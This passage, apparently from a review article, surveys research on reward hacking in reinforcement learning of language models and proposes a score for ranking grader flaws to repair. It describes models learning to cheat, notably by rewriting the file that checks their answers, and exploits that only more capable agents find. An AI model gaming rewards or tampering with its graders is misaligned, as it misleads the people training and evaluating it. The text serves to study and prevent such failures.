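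Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the prompts, answers and rewards isn't enough to detect this kind of failure, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finding the errors requires other information about what is correct, and a metamorphic relation provides some. If a tester changes the first digit of a correct answer and the grader still accepts it, the tester has found a flaw before training starts. Checking answers during training also helped. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust training, the model reached 95.2 percent correct.

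### What the model can already do

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In Rad and colleagues' equations, an answer that starts with zero probability never appears later. In practice, almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, but a rare exploit may not appear in a run of ordinary length.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting model matters. The task is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, but the model can also rewrite the file that checks its answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2 percent cheated. They had kept only solutions that passed the flawed check, which let the cheating ones through. After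 the same reinforcement learning, two of the fine-tuned models cheated in more than 96 percent of their final answers, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did.

The cheating also carried over to other coding tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites a broader result from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment. The wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts, and Zhang notes that they lacked the cheating behind that result. A score on held-out tasks would not reveal wider misalignment.

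More capable models can also find exploits that weaker ones miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in an Atari game and simulations of traffic, COVID policy and insulin treatment. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse at the real task, and with four of those five the decline was sudden.

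In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars from slowing down. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 27 metres per second. If one car stops and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, so the reward is higher even though one driver never arrives. A tester could have found this flaw by scoring both situations, but a trial run with a small network would not have revealed it.

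Arunkumar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini, more preparation before reinforcement learning. Its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from the padding flaw rose from 0.017, which could have been chance, to 0.087.

### When many tasks accept the same wrong answer

Li and colleagues tested whether it matters that tasks share an error. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from none to several to all.

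Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16 percent and varied widely between runs. The contrast was much clearer under GRPO, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by about 66 in the second.

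Because the network uses the same weights for every problem, when it answers "07" on one problem, accepting that answer makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. This effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network.

Two repairs that removed equally many errors had different effects. Removing the wrong answer that worked everywhere left the network 98.7 percent accurate, while removing all the one-off errors left it 90.9 percent accurate. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38.

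This may explain why the studies disagree. The false accepts in MBPP are specific to particular exercises, while rewriting the test file works on every *Countdown-Code* task. Listing the trains likewise works on every puzzle that Helff and colleagues used to train a model with two different graders. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Their network had about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has measured this kind of sharing in a real language model and grader.

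### A proposal for ranking violations

A team that finds hundreds of violations has to decide which to repair first. The following ranking is a proposal that combines these findings, and no published study has tested it.

For each way of getting a wrong answer accepted, the team estimates three things on every task t:

- aₜ, the share of the starting model's attempts that use it
- rₜ, the reward it earns there, which is zero if the grader rejects it
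- mₜ, the model's average reward on the task

The priority score is the sum over all tasks

S = Σ aₜ(rₜ − mₜ).

Training makes attempts more likely if they score above the average for their task and less likely if they score below it, so S estimates how strongly the first training steps will push the model towards the exploit. If aₜ = a and mₜ = m on all N tasks, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 on a share u of them, then S = Na(u − m). The model should therefore use the exploit more often at first if u is greater than m. Li and colleagues derive essentially the same threshold for a simplified version of their experiment.

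The table gives four invented examples from a set of 1,000 tasks where the average reward is 0.3 and an accepted answer earns 1. The percentages apply only to the tasks counted in the next two columns.

| Exploit | Share of attempts | Tasks that accept it | Tasks that reject it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number that is nearly right | 10% | 200 | 200 | 8.0 |
| Rewriting the test file | 0.2% | 1,000 | 0 | 1.4 |
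| A wrong program that passes one weak test suite | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Printing "error" | 5% | 100 | 900 | −10.0 |

A flaw with a negative score can still be unsafe, because a capable model may learn which 100 tasks accept "error" and print it only on those tasks. Counting only the tasks that accept the exploit gives a worst-case score, which is 100 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5 for this flaw.

To estimate aₜ, the team can sample answers from the model just before reinforcement learning begins. Sampling should come after any fine-tuning, because the *Countdown-Code* models changed so much at that stage. In this example, sixteen attempts per task would give 16,000 attempts, and the model would rewrite the test file in about 32 of them. An exploit that is equally rare per attempt but works on only one task would have about a 3 percent chance of appearing. Someone also has to check that accepted answers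 flagged as wrong really are wrong. In the MBPP experiment, counting every program that failed the extra tests as a bug would have given roughly twice the real number.

The score describes only the start of training. As the model improves, mₜ rises on the easier tasks and an exploit gains less there, but the exploit keeps almost its full advantage on tasks the model can't solve honestly. A score of zero may mean only that the starting model is too weak to find the exploit, so the team should also try a stronger model. The team should repair anything that lets a model tamper with its grader, whatever the score, because that kind of cheating may spread to other behaviour. The score also doesn't measure how much an exploit disrupts honest work, which is how "python" and "Certainly" differed.

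Even a rough ranking could save a lot of work. In the MBPP experiment, 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the false accepts. Researchers could test the proposal by repairing the highest-scoring flaws in one copy of a flawed task set and an equal number of randomly chosen flaws in another. They could then train the same model on each copy and compare the results on held-out tasks.
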